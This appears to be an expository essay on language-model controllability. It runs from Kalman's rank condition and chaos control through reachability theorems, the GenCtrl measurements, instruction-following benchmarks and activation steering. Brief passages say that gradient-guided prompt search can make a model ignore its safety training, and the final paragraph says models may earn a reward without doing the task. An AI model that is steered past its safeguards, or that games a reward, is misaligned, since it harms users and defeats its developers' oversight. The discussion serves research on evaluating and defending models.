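Li and colleagues claimed more broadly in March 2025 that large language models are chaotic systems. To calculate their "quasi-Lyapunov exponent", they change one number inside a layer, divide the resulting change in each output number by the change they made, and take the logarithm. They call the exponent "quasi" because it measures sensitivity within a single forward pass rather than a long-run average, and because each layer computes a different function. They also define an exponent for repeated token generation but report no measurements of it.

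Their other evidence came from 11,528 multiple-choice questions in Chinese. In every layer, they zeroed the 5 percent of values closest to zero, and accuracy fell by more than 20 percent. But this changes the computation at every layer, whereas the definition of chaos concerns two runs of the same system from slightly different starting states. Such a change could also reduce the accuracy of a system that isn't chaotic.

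A measured exponent can also depend on the method of measurement. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, arranged tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each one based on its neighbours. The exponent measured how fast a one-token difference between two rings spread when both used the same random numbers. It depended on the number of neighbours in the same way in all 19 models tested, so that pattern came from the design of the ring. However, the exponent rose from slightly negative to clearly positive during the training of a single model, so it also depended partly on the model.

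Unlike ordinary generation, the ring can replace a token it has already produced. When Vera Zúñiga changed one token during ordinary generation, the change remained in all 32 trials on each of three models, because the model never replaces a token it has written. The change's persistence therefore doesn't show that differences grow exponentially.

### What remains predictable in a chaotic loop

Chaos limits long-range prediction for anyone who knows the state only approximately. In the most chaotic unsteered loops that Jones found in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, λ was between 0.30 and 0.88. At those rates, an error of one part in a million would grow as large as the state itself within about 15 to 50 steps. Jones argues that even a full explanation of one forward pass would not predict a long run, because explanations describe the state far less precisely than the prediction would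 require. An engineer with an exact copy of the model and identical arithmetic could still reproduce the run bit for bit.

Other features of the loop can be predicted without following every step. At certain settings, a repeating cycle disappears, but the loop still slows down when it passes near where the cycle used to be. Before running the tests, Jones used the model's derivatives to predict how many steps each such passage would take. One of his two methods was correct to within one turn of the old cycle in 42 of 48 cases.

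Small changes in steering could have abrupt effects. At one temperature, with a steering strength of 0.0642, the loop repeated "The existence" indefinitely. At 0.0652, it alternated irregularly between "The question" and "The existence". Jones concludes that steering a loop like this slightly more strongly won't necessarily have a slightly stronger effect. He didn't test whether this applies to ordinary generation.

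A small correction at every step can also keep two copies of a chaotic loop close together. Jones ran two copies of a loop and replaced a share c of each copy's output with the other's. This multiplies a small difference between them by 1 − 2c, while the loop itself multiplies it by e^λ on average. The difference should therefore shrink if c is greater than (1 − e^(−λ))/2. For a loop with λ = 0.098, this threshold is 4.6 percent, and copies that started close together synchronized when c was between 4.5 and 5 percent. Two other loops fit the prediction less well, and one still had occasional bursts of disagreement above its predicted threshold.

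## What does control theory require of a controllable network?

A system is controllable if its inputs affect every part of its state, and affect the parts differently enough to produce any chosen combination of values. Determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. By the 1960s, engineers had exact conditions for the controllability of linear systems, which are much simpler than neural networks. In 2023, two groups of researchers applied the same ideas to language models.

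### A test for linear systems

In a linear system, each new state is a weighted sum of the current state and the input:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t)

Here x(t) is a list of n numbers describing the system at step t, and u(t) is the input that a person or a program chooses. The matrix A determines how the state changes by itself, and B determines how the input affects it. After n steps, the state is:

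x(n) = Aⁿx(0) + Aⁿ⁻¹Bu(0) + … + ABu(n − 2) + Bu(n − 1)

The term Aⁿx(0) is where the system would end up with no input. The inputs can add any combination of the columns of B, AB, and so on up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. They can therefore produce every possible state exactly when those columns point in n independent directions, which is Kalman's rank condition:

rank [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] = n

*Lectures on Controllability and Observability* (Kalman, 1968) gives this condition for both systems that change in steps and systems that change continuously. A system that fails it remains uncontrollable even with more time. If inputs can't bring a system from zero to a given state in n steps, they can't do so in any larger number of steps.

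Suppose the state consists of two numbers. Without any input, the first halves at each step and the second falls to 90 percent of its value, so A has 0.5 and 0.9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the input affects only the first number, then B = (1, 0) and:

x₁(t + 1) = 0.5x₁(t) + u(t)
x₂(t + 1) = 0.9x₂(t)

AB is (0.5, 0), which points in the same direction as B, so the rank is 1 instead of 2. If x₂ starts at 10, it will be 9 after one step, 8.1 after two and about 3.49 after ten, so its value is predictable even though no input can change it.

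If the input affects both numbers equally, then B = (1, 1) and AB = (0.5, 0.9). These point in different directions, so the rank is 2. An input of −2.5 followed by one of 2.25 takes the system from (0, 0) to (1, 0). The first input moves both numbers to −2.5. At the next step they shrink to −1.25 and −2.25, and adding 2.25 gives 1 and 0. A single input can control both numbers because they shrink at different rates.

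If both shrank to 90 percent at each step, the same input could not separate them, because the difference between them would shrink at the same rate regardless of the input. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) shows that, for this type of system, when the numbers on the diagonal of A are all different, one input controls the whole system if it directly affects every part of the state.

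A system can pass the test and still be hard to control. If the rates were 0.5 and 0.51, the same move would take inputs of −100 and 51, which real equipment might not be able to supply. A system may also be unable to stay in a state it can reach. To hold the original system at (1, 0), the shared input would have to be 0.5 at every step for the first number and zero for the second. A constant input can hold only states in which the second number is five times the first, such as (2, 10).

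### What noise changes

Random disturbances add a term w(t) to the equation:

x(t + 1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t)

Noise doesn't change the rank, which depends only on A and B, but it does limit how precisely a controller can hold a target. For example, a controller might try to hold a single number at 5 when that number follows x(t + 1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t), where the disturbances w(t) are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1.

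A constant input of 0.5 gives the right average, but the state varies around it with a standard deviation of 0.1 / √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.23. A controller that measures the state at every step can choose u(t) = 5 − 0.9x(t). The next state is then 5 + w(t), with a standard deviation of 0.1. No controller can do better, because each disturbance arrives after the controller has chosen its input. If the measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the state under this controller rises to about 0.13.

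With two numbers and one input, control is even less precise because the input can correct only one combination of the two errors at each step. Noise almost always prevents an exact match, so a definition of controllability for noisy systems has to allow a tolerance, as with the thermostat, or require only that the system reach the target with high probability.

### Reachable, controllable, stabilisable and observable

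In the 1968 lectures, Kalman defines a state as reachable if inputs can take the system from zero to that state, and as controllable if inputs can take the system from that state to zero. A state can be controllable but not reachable. For example, a system might erase its second number at every step, with A diagonal with entries 0.5 and 0, and B = (1, 0). An input can bring any state to zero in one step, but no input can make the second number non-zero. In linear systems that change in steps by a fixed rule, every reachable state is controllable. Every controllable state is also reachable if A has a non-zero determinant, meaning that the system never erases information about its state.

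Gilbert (1963) quotes an earlier definition by Kalman, under which a system is controllable only if inputs can take it from any state to any other in finite time. The rank condition tests for this stronger property. Cheng and colleagues apply the same idea to conversations.

Stabilisability, a weaker property than controllability, is often enough in practice. A system is stabilisable if any part that the inputs can't affect decays to zero by itself. With rates of 0.5 and 0.9 and B = (1, 0), the input can't affect the second number, but that number falls below 1 percent of its starting value after 44 steps. If its rate were 1.1, it would grow 117-fold in 50 steps and no input could stop it, although the system would still be deterministic and easy to predict.

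If the input affected both numbers, a controller could prevent this growth by setting u(t) = −0.5x₂(t). The second number would then shrink to 60 percent of its previous value at each step, and the first would also approach zero. This is feedback, because the input depends on the current state.

| Diagonal of A | B | Zero to any state | Any state to zero | Stabilisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.9 | (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes |
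| 0.5, 0.9 | (1, 0) | no | no | yes |
| 0.5, 0 | (1, 0) | no | yes | yes |
| 0.5, 1.1 | (1, 0) | no | no | no |
| 0.5, 1.1 | (1, 1) | yes | yes | yes |

Feedback requires information about the state. A system is observable if someone can work out its full state from its outputs. Suppose a sensor reads only the sum of the two numbers in the first system, and the system receives no input. If the sensor reads 3 and then 1.9, the state at the first reading must have been (2, 1), because 2 + 1 = 3 and 0.5 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. A sensor that reads only the first number would give no information about the second.

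According to a theorem in Kalman's 1963 paper, any linear system can be divided into four parts, according to whether each part is controllable and whether it is observable. If the system starts at rest, the relation between its inputs and outputs depends only on the part that is both controllable and observable. Kalman's example is an electrical circuit with a coil and a capacitor whose values are matched in a particular way. The applied voltage changes one combination of the flux in the coil and the charge on the capacitor, while the current depends on a different combination. If the circuit starts at rest, it therefore behaves like a plain resistor, and external tests would not reveal the coil or the capacitor.

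### When an input exists but is hard to find

In a linear system without limits on the inputs, the equation that shows a suitable input exists can also be solved to find it. Nonlinear systems, which include neural networks, are harder. *Kalman's controllability rank condition* (Sontag, 1991) describes how the rank test generalises to a test of a weaker property called accessibility. This means roughly that the inputs can move the system in enough independent directions to reach a whole region of states, though not necessarily every state. For example, a boat in a strong current may be able to steer and change its speed but never get back upstream.

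For a language model, even a proof that a suitable prompt exists may be of little practical use. A vocabulary of 65,000 tokens allows more than 10⁴⁸ ten-token prompts, far too many to try one by one. A person may still find a suitable prompt quickly, because ordinary requests often work.

### Controlling a chaotic system

A chaotic system can be controlled even though its long-range behaviour is difficult to predict. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to turn chaotic motion into a regular cycle with small, timed adjustments to one of the system's settings. A chaotic system typically has infinitely many cycles it could follow, but they are unstable, so the slightest deviation from one grows. The method uses feedback to stabilise one of these cycles.

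The logistic map, a simple population model that replaces x with rx(1 − x) at each step, is chaotic at r = 3.9. It has a fixed point at about 0.74359, and if x starts exactly there, it never changes. A small deviation from the fixed point nearly doubles at each step and changes sign. For example, if x is 0.74859, which is 0.005 above the fixed point, the next value is about 0.0096 below it.

A controller can correct this by changing r for one step. Near this point, raising r by 0.01 raises the next value by about 0.0019, so the controller should raise r by about ten times the deviation, to 3.95 in this case. The next value is then 0.74340, only 0.0002 too low. Repeating the calculation at each step keeps x close to 0.74359, with smaller and smaller changes to r.

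If the controller may change r by no more than 0.05, it has to wait until x happens to come within about 0.005 of the target, which might take about a hundred steps. A disturbance larger than that distance can throw the system off again. Ott and colleagues identify the waiting time and the effect of noise as important issues. Their method can work from measurements, without equations for the system, and experimenters soon used it to hold a physical system on one cycle and switch it to another.

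In *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended the method to systems with more dimensions. In the logistic map, the controller needs to forecast only one step ahead, so it can work even though an approximate measurement isn't enough to forecast the uncontrolled system 100 steps ahead. But the method holds a system on cycles that already exist, which doesn't show that small adjustments can take a chaotic system to any state and keep it there.

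### A language model as a control system

In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues treat a language model as a system whose state is all the text so far. At each step, either the user adds a token, which is the control input, or the model generates one. The output is the last few tokens of the text. An output is reachable from a starting text if some prompt makes the model generate it. They exclude the trivial case in which the user types the output.

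This system differs from Kalman's in several ways. Its state consists of discrete tokens, so the input can't be adjusted by arbitrarily small amounts. The state also grows at every step, and the user and the model take turns changing it. There is no fixed-size matrix whose rank would determine whether the system is controllable.

Bhargava and colleagues assume greedy decoding, which makes the system deterministic. Under their strictest definition, a model is controllable if every possible sequence of tokens is reachable from every starting text. No model can meet this definition if prompts have a length limit, because each prompt produces only one output. With a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens, for example, there are 65,000 times as many possible eleven-token outputs as ten-token prompts, so prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 65,000 of those outputs from a given starting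 text.

Most of these unreachable outputs are gibberish, which limits the result's practical importance. Still, because of this result, any useful claim about controllability has to name a smaller set of targets. Bhargava and colleagues therefore also use a statistical measure. They choose pairs of starting texts and target outputs, and a maximum prompt length k. The model is "k-ε controllable" on those pairs if the target is unreachable with prompts up to that length for at most a share ε of the pairs.

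### Reaching any meaningful sentence

*Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) limits the targets to meaningful sentences, defined as those that someone could build from pieces of text on the internet. These sentences don't have to be true or sensible. The paper defines a meaning as a group of sentences that a given classifier treats as equivalent.

They also account for sampling by treating it as noise added to a deterministic system. Sampling gives every token some probability, however small, so a model can in principle produce any sentence from any prompt. Reachability alone is therefore almost worthless as a measure of control. Even if each token of a 20-token sentence has a probability of 50 percent, the model produces the whole sentence only about once in a million attempts.

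Soatto and colleagues therefore call a model controllable only if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input makes the model produce it with a probability close to one. This standard is demanding, because a 20-token sentence appears 99 percent of the time only if its tokens have an average probability of about 99.95 percent each. But the user can choose the starting point, which makes the standard easier to meet. The paper's later definition for conversations is closer to Kalman's and requires that the user can reach any chosen ending from any earlier text.

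For this later definition, they proved one necessary condition and one sufficient condition. The necessary condition is that, for any recent tokens and any desired next token, some choice of earlier tokens makes the model produce that next token. The sufficient condition is much stronger. Whatever the rest of the text contains, each token placed at a single position must lead to a different next token, so that every token in the vocabulary can be produced. Real models are very unlikely to meet this condition, because changing one word in a long text often leaves the next token the same.

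Soatto and colleagues conclude that well-trained chatbots are controllable within the space of meanings. This depends on their postulate that each meaning the model can produce corresponds to exactly one meaning of the text that led to it, so that a user can work back from a desired reply to a prompt. They call this postulate "the most fragile element of our analysis" and say that testing it would take experiments too large to be feasible. Their own experiments tested whether language models can judge complete sentences as people do, not whether prompts can steer them. The paper therefore provides useful definitions but little evidence that any model is controllable. Cheng and colleagues similarly criticize theories of this kind for often relying on impractical assumptions.

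### A limit on one attention head

Bhargava and colleagues proved a result without such a postulate, but only for a single attention head, one of the many units in a model that carry out attention. For each token, the head computes a weighted average of vectors, one from every token it can use. The theorem gives a condition under which no prompt of k tokens can make the head produce a chosen output.

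Let y be the head's output for one token of the starting text when there is no prompt. Part of y may point at right angles to the desired output, and the prompt has to cancel this part, y⊥. The prompt's influence is limited in two ways. Each of its tokens has a weight of at most e^α in the average, before the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and contributes a vector no longer than σᵥM. If the tokens of the starting text have a total weight of g, the prompt can cancel y⊥ only if:

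g‖y⊥‖ ≤ k e^α σᵥM, where α = σ_q σ_k M Mₓ / √d

M is the greatest length of any vector that represents a token in the prompt, and Mₓ is the greatest length for the starting text. The three σ values are the largest singular values of the head's weight matrices, which measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector, and d is the number of dimensions the head uses to compare tokens. If the inequality fails for any token of the starting text, the desired output is unreachable.

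Suppose g is 100, y⊥ has length 0.28, e^α is 5 and σᵥM is 1. The left side is then 28 and the right side is 5k. No prompt of five or fewer tokens can succeed, but the theorem doesn't rule out a prompt of six. The limit on how much of the starting text's influence a prompt can overcome rises in proportion to the prompt's length.

The theorem can show that an output is unreachable but not that it is reachable. It also becomes weak when α is large. At α = 10, e^α is about 22,000, and the theorem would not rule out even a one-token prompt in this example. A full model combines many heads over many layers with other operations, so a limit on one head doesn't directly give a limit on the text the model can produce.

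### What short prompts could reach in 2023

Bhargava and colleagues also tested Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. They took 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia articles and searched for a short prompt to place before each passage so that the model's top prediction would be the token that actually came next. They found a prompt of at most ten tokens that worked more than 97 percent of the time.

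These were relatively easy targets, because a language model is trained to give the real next token a high probability. For 25 of the passages, the researchers also tried to reach each of the model's 75 most likely next tokens. They succeeded at least 85 percent of the time with every model. When they chose targets evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely, they reached only 46 percent of them with Falcon-7b.

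The targets they reached in this last test took prompts of about the same length, whatever the target's rank. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. So a token's low probability under one prompt was a poor guide to whether another prompt could produce it.

All these figures are minimums, because the searches may have missed prompts that work. But each target was a single token, and the passages were so short that a ten-token prompt made up between a quarter and more than half of the model's input. Controlling a longer reply is harder, since the same prompt has to lead to the right choice at every position. The results show that short prompts strongly influenced small models from 2023, but not how well a user can control a full answer from a current model.

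### Unwanted outputs are reachable too

The definition of controllability covers bad targets as well as good ones. A user who can make a model produce any meaningful sentence can make it produce insults and instructions for crimes. Soatto and colleagues point out that an adversary could steer a controllable chatbot toward any state. A company that wants a safe model therefore wants its users to control some outputs but not others.

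Judging the danger by reachability alone exaggerates it in one respect. A model that follows instructions may produce an offensive sentence because the user asked it to repeat that sentence, which gives the user nothing new. A case is more serious when the model supplies information the user didn't have or takes a harmful action.

A single successful prompt shows that an output is reachable, but showing that an output is unreachable is much harder because it requires an argument that covers every allowed prompt. Sampling many inputs can show which outputs are common but, as with adversarial examples, can easily miss a rare prompt that produces the output in question. Bhargava and colleagues' finding about unlikely tokens suggests that a few prompt tokens may be enough to produce a harmful answer that almost never appears in ordinary use.

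Soatto and colleagues suggest giving the operator, as well as the user, a control input. At each turn, the system would estimate how likely the conversation is to end in toxic text, and would add a correction before that happened. The correction should change harmless conversations as little as possible. The outputs a user can reach would then depend on both the user's prompts and the operator's corrections.

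To choose the best corrections, the operator would have to account for an adversary looking for the best way around them. Soatto and colleagues don't expect this problem to be computationally tractable for chatbots without further assumptions, such as treating the system as linear.

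## How controllable are models when it is measured?

Ordinary requests control some properties of a model's reply almost perfectly and others hardly at all, and turning off sampling changes this little. The most direct measurements come from GenCtrl, a toolkit that Cheng and colleagues at Apple released in January 2026. It tests experimentally whether a model meets the control-theory definition of controllability, and it works with any model that accepts a prompt, without access to the weights.

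### Estimating what a user can reach

An experimenter first chooses a set of opening prompts, a set of requests, and a measurement of the reply, such as its length. If the measurement is continuous, the experimenter also sets a tolerance and divides the range into bins. GenCtrl then works in three steps:

1. It takes one opening prompt, sends requests drawn at random, and records the bin into which each reply falls. These bins are the estimated reachable set for that opening prompt.
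2. It does the same for many other opening prompts.
3. It intersects the sets, keeping only the bins that appear in every one.

Suppose the requests ask for sentences of one to ten words, and the replies have 2, 3, 5 or 8 words after "Hi", 2, 3 or 5 after "Hello", and 3, 5 or 8 after "Hey". The estimated controllable set then contains only 3 and 5.

Random sampling can miss a reachable bin by bad luck. If each reply has a probability of at least p of falling in a bin, then m independent replies all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. With N bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this at or below δ, the experimenter needs:

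m ≥ ln(δ / N) / ln(1 − p)

With N = 10, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives −5.298 / −0.0513, or 103.3, so each opening prompt needs 104 samples. The number of samples must also be at least N. The formula is cautious, and in a check on Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, about 40 samples were enough.

The intersection can go wrong in the other direction, by keeping a bin that many opening prompts can't reach. GenCtrl counts a bin as controllable if at least a share 1 − α of opening prompts can reach it. A bin that falls short of this share appears in all k sets with a probability below (1 − α)ᵏ. This leads to a second requirement:

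k ≥ ln(εδ) / ln(1 − α)

Here ε limits the amount of wrongly kept bins, and δ is the accepted risk of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, the result is −5.991 / −0.1054, or 56.9, so the experimenter needs 57 opening prompts.

With these two numbers, the guaranteed overall confidence is about 5 percent, not 95, because all 57 reachable sets and the intersection have to be right. If δ_R is the risk for each reachable set and δ_C is the risk for the intersection, the guaranteed confidence for k reachable sets is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ, which is 0.95⁵⁸ when both risks are 0.05.

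Each reachable set therefore needs a much stricter δ. One combination that works is δ_C = 0.025, which requires 64 opening prompts, and δ_R = 0.0004, which requires 198 samples per prompt. That makes 12,672 conversations instead of 5,928. The total only about doubles because the number of samples depends on the logarithm of δ. GenCtrl automatically searches for the combination that needs the fewest samples.

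The guarantee applies only to the chosen requests, opening prompts and measurement. It also doesn't cover bins that the requests reach with probability below p, so with p = 0.05, the estimate may miss an output that only 1% of requests produce.

### Asking for a level of formality

Cheng and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with greedy decoding. After an unrelated opening prompt, a simulated user asked for a story with a formality level chosen at random between 0 and 100 percent. A separate neural network scored the story's formality. If the level was wrong, the model received an automatic message giving the requested level, the actual level, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. Each conversation had up to five turns.

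Without examples, none of the three models could reach the whole range of formality within five turns, and all leaned towards formal language. When the first request included five example stories with their formality levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still didn't. For the two successful models, one turn with examples worked better than five turns of feedback without them, while SmolLM3-3B gained more from feedback.

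Two of Qwen3-4B's conversations show how it used this information. When asked for 25.65 percent formality, it adapted the nearest example, "Wow I'm so tired", into a complaint about the weather that scored 12.27 percent. After the feedback, it wrote "i'm really fed up with the rain today", which scored 25.24 percent. When asked for 96.31 percent, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once" on its second attempt, which scored 99.64 percent. It then changed only the last words, and its fifth attempt repeated its second. Even these replies were close enough, because the experiment allowed an error of ten percentage points.

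In many other conversations, the formality overshot the target and did not settle. A thermostat settles because the heater's effect on the temperature is known and the correction shrinks with the error. A language model is also given the size of its error, but it probably cannot accurately predict how much a new wording will change the score.

Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, tested without examples, the share of the range they could reach kept rising with size. Calibration, the match between the requested level and the actual one, improved most among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested level by about 25 percentage points on average, whereas choosing a level at random would miss by 33.

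### Reaching a value without being able to choose it

In the other tasks, control depended heavily on what the user asked for. Qwen3-4B produced an odd or even number on request every time. But when asked for a sentence with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters, it could reach only 7 percent of the range and often wrote stock sentences such as "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". Gemma3-4B reached 61 percent of the range on that task but could not reliably produce both odd and even numbers.

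SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, but it was not controllable because it failed after some opening prompts. Averaging accuracy over prompts can hide such failures.

Cheng and colleagues also tested text-to-image models by asking for between 0 and 20 objects of a given kind on a white background. For the best model, FLUX-s, the correlation between the requested and actual numbers was above 0.9, but the typical error was still 3.5 objects. When asked to put an object in a corner, the models tended to put it in the centre.

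Colour saturation is the clearest case of models reaching values without calibration. FLUX-s and SDXL produced images across the whole range of saturation, so they meet GenCtrl's definition of controllability. But the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1, so asking for a strongly coloured image hardly helped a user get one. The paper's main text calls saturation "not controllable", while its appendix more precisely describes these two models as theoretically controllable but not calibrated.

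### Does greedy decoding give more control?

Deterministic (greedy) decoding improved calibration somewhat, but it did not make an uncontrollable model controllable. SmolLM3-3B failed to cover the range of formality even with greedy decoding. When Cheng and colleagues repeated the language tasks with sampling at a temperature of 0.7, they found the same broad trends, but the replies were more spread out, especially for odd and even numbers, and matched the requests less closely.

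When a model samples its answers, the share of the range it reaches is a weak measure of controllability, and calibration is more useful. Given enough samples, a program that ignored every request and replied with a random level of formality would produce replies in every bin after every opening prompt, so GenCtrl would count it as fully controllable. A greedy model that scrambled its requests would also pass, but a user could note which request gave which result and send that request again.

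People also have trouble steering image models. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) showed participants an image that a model had generated and asked them to reproduce it with the same model. Because the model had already produced the image, any failure was a failure of steering. Across ten image models, other people rated 60 percent of the attempts as unsatisfactory. After five tries, the last image was closer to the goal than the first only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

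Most of these models start from a random seed, and the participants didn't know the seed behind the goal image. In a repeat of the experiment, they could choose the seed as well as the prompt, but this made no significant difference. Restricting a model to a single seed brought people closer to their goals but limited what the model could produce. A different interface helped much more, and the improvement was more than twice as large when participants could steer by choosing among suggested images instead of rewriting their prompts.

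Vafa and colleagues separate the two problems with a simple formula. Let r* be the value to the user of the best possible output, r_S the value of the best output that the model can produce, and r_U the value of what the user actually gets. Then:

r* − r_U = (r* − r_S) + (r_S − r_U)

The first bracket is the shortfall in what the model can produce, and the second is the shortfall in steering. If the best possible image is worth 10 to a user, the model's best is worth 9 and the user gets one worth 4, steering accounts for 5 of the 6 lost points. A better model with the same interface might therefore not help this user much.

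### Why searches reach more than requests do

GenCtrl's experiments allow different inputs from those of Bhargava and colleagues, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. GenCtrl samples ordinary requests, such as "Generate a story that is 40% formal". Bhargava and colleagues searched for any sequence of tokens that would work, whether or not a person would write it, and found that short prompts can make even some of a model's least likely tokens the most likely.

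Search methods of this kind can use the model's weights. One of the most effective, greedy coordinate gradient, calculates which token swaps are likely to make the target output more probable, tests some of them, keeps the best and repeats. Attackers can use it to find prompts that make a model ignore its safety training. If one request in a million produces a certain output, a search might find that request, while 104 random samples would have about a 0.01 percent chance of including it.

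Some strange prompt could therefore quite possibly make SmolLM3-3B write at the levels of formality that it missed, although a whole story is harder to control than a single token. GenCtrl's results are more relevant to someone who writes ordinary requests, while a search for such prompts is the better test for a company that wants to know whether an attacker could obtain a harmful output.

### Changing one thing and moving another

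A model can make a requested change exactly and still alter other properties of a text that the user wanted to keep. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured this by asking models to rewrite texts. They scored each text from 0 to 1 for reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, so each text was a point in four dimensions. They split the error into miscalibration (moving too far or not far enough in the requested direction) and side effects (movement at right angles to that direction).

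Suppose a user wants to raise reading difficulty from 0.4 to 0.8 and leave formality at 0.4, but the rewrite has a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7. Difficulty rose by half the requested amount, so the miscalibration is 0.5. The rewrite moved a total distance of √(0.2² + 0.3²), or 0.36. The side-effect score is the unwanted change in formality divided by that distance, 0.3/0.36, or 0.83. The total error is the distance from the rewrite to the target, which is also 0.36.

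Miscalibration fell from 0.667 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 0.455 in the 70-billion-parameter version, but side effects remained large in every model family. Even Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the Llama models, had a median side-effect score of 0.718. When asked to make a text harder to read, models also made it more formal, and they did worse when the user wanted it harder to read but less formal. These models used greedy decoding, so sampling can't explain the side effects.

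Sampling even helped when a program could measure the results. Chang and colleagues had the 8-billion-parameter model write several versions and kept the one closest to the target. With four versions, the median error was 0.404, slightly lower than the 0.429 for a single answer from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. Further gains were slow, and doubling the number of versions never reduced the error by more than 0.031. More detailed prompts improved calibration, but most of the side effects remained.

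### Following several instructions at once

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instruction following, tested whether 14 newer models could satisfy one to three precise conditions at the end of a conversation, such as putting a keyword at an exact position. A program checked the results. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every condition in 48.4 percent of tasks, and the average was 25.1 percent.

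The benchmark includes only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved at least once in eight attempts, so each was already possible for a strong model. The low scores therefore mostly reflect unreliable control, though the tasks are also harder than typical requests.

Success fell from 33.4 percent with one condition to 20.5 percent with two and 12.5 percent with three. Each added condition gave models another chance to fail, though the individual conditions did not become harder to meet. If a model had an independent 33.4 percent chance of meeting each of three conditions, it would meet all three 3.7 percent of the time. The actual figure is higher, probably because some conditions are easy for most models and others are hard for all of them.

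In conversations of four to ten turns, the models followed conditions from the first message as often as those from the last, so they weren't forgetting earlier instructions. Reasoning before answering helped more than increasing model size. Reasoning raised the score of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3 to 37.6 percent, while going from the 4-billion-parameter version to the 27-billion one without reasoning added about 7 points.

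Models were much better at following broader instructions, such as keeping a persona or writing for a certain audience. Three judge models found, on average, that they followed 90.6 percent of these. But a typical task contained nearly seven such instructions, and the models followed all of them in only 53 to 76.5 percent of tasks.

The scope of an instruction also matters. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, asked models to write documents. Some instructions applied to one section, for example that it should be in German, and others applied to the whole document. These are some of the average scores, where 1 means that a model met every condition:

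| Model | Conditions on single sections | Conditions on the whole document |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The leading models had little trouble with single sections, even in documents with dozens of conditions. They did worse on whole documents, although those tasks had far fewer conditions. However, the two columns come from different tasks, and GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model, oddly scored as well as GPT-5.5 on whole documents. Another language model judged whether many of the conditions were met, and it agreed only moderately well with human judges. The strong results for single sections are therefore more convincing than the exact size of the drop on whole documents.

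### Adding a vector to the model's internal state

Someone with access to the weights can use activation steering instead of a prompt. The steering vector is often, as in Jones's experiments, the difference between the model's average internal states on examples that show the desired behaviour and on examples that don't.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, compared this with ordinary prompting at three levels of precision. For one personality trait, the general aim was to express autonomy, the required manner was to describe decisions as the speaker's own, and the exact target was to include the word "self-authored". The table gives the average scores of Gemma-2-9B for personality traits, on a scale from 0 to 4 that combines success at the target with fluency and following the user's question:

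| Method | General aim | Required manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Average-difference vector | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained on example answers | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Vectors worked as well as prompts for general aims, but the simple average-difference vector failed to produce a particular word. This makes sense because a constant push in one direction can change the tone of every sentence but can't easily place one word at a suitable point. Strengthening the vector increased the intended effect up to a point, then damaged fluency and made the model worse at answering the question.

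A steering vector that works in one setting may also fail in another. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that results vary with the concept, prompt template, dataset and layer. On some inputs, a vector can have the opposite effect. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes much of this to the examples used to compute the vector, which is the average of the differences between positive and negative examples. When those differences point in many directions, no single vector can represent them, and steering is less reliable.

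Activation steering often has side effects too. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to steer 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 47 to 52 responded reliably. Steering one of these typically changed 22 to 33 others. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors.

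Some side effects were asymmetric. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever vector comes first. Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by using unsteered text to learn how a change in one layer affects later layers. For side effects that their method flagged as large, it correctly predicted whether the trait would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 percent of cases, though engineers don't yet have a way to prevent these effects.

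### Training that changes more than intended

Fine-tuning gives a developer the most power over a model because it changes the weights, but the developer controls only the examples and the rewards. The model may learn something broader than the examples were meant to teach, or find a way to earn the reward without doing the task.

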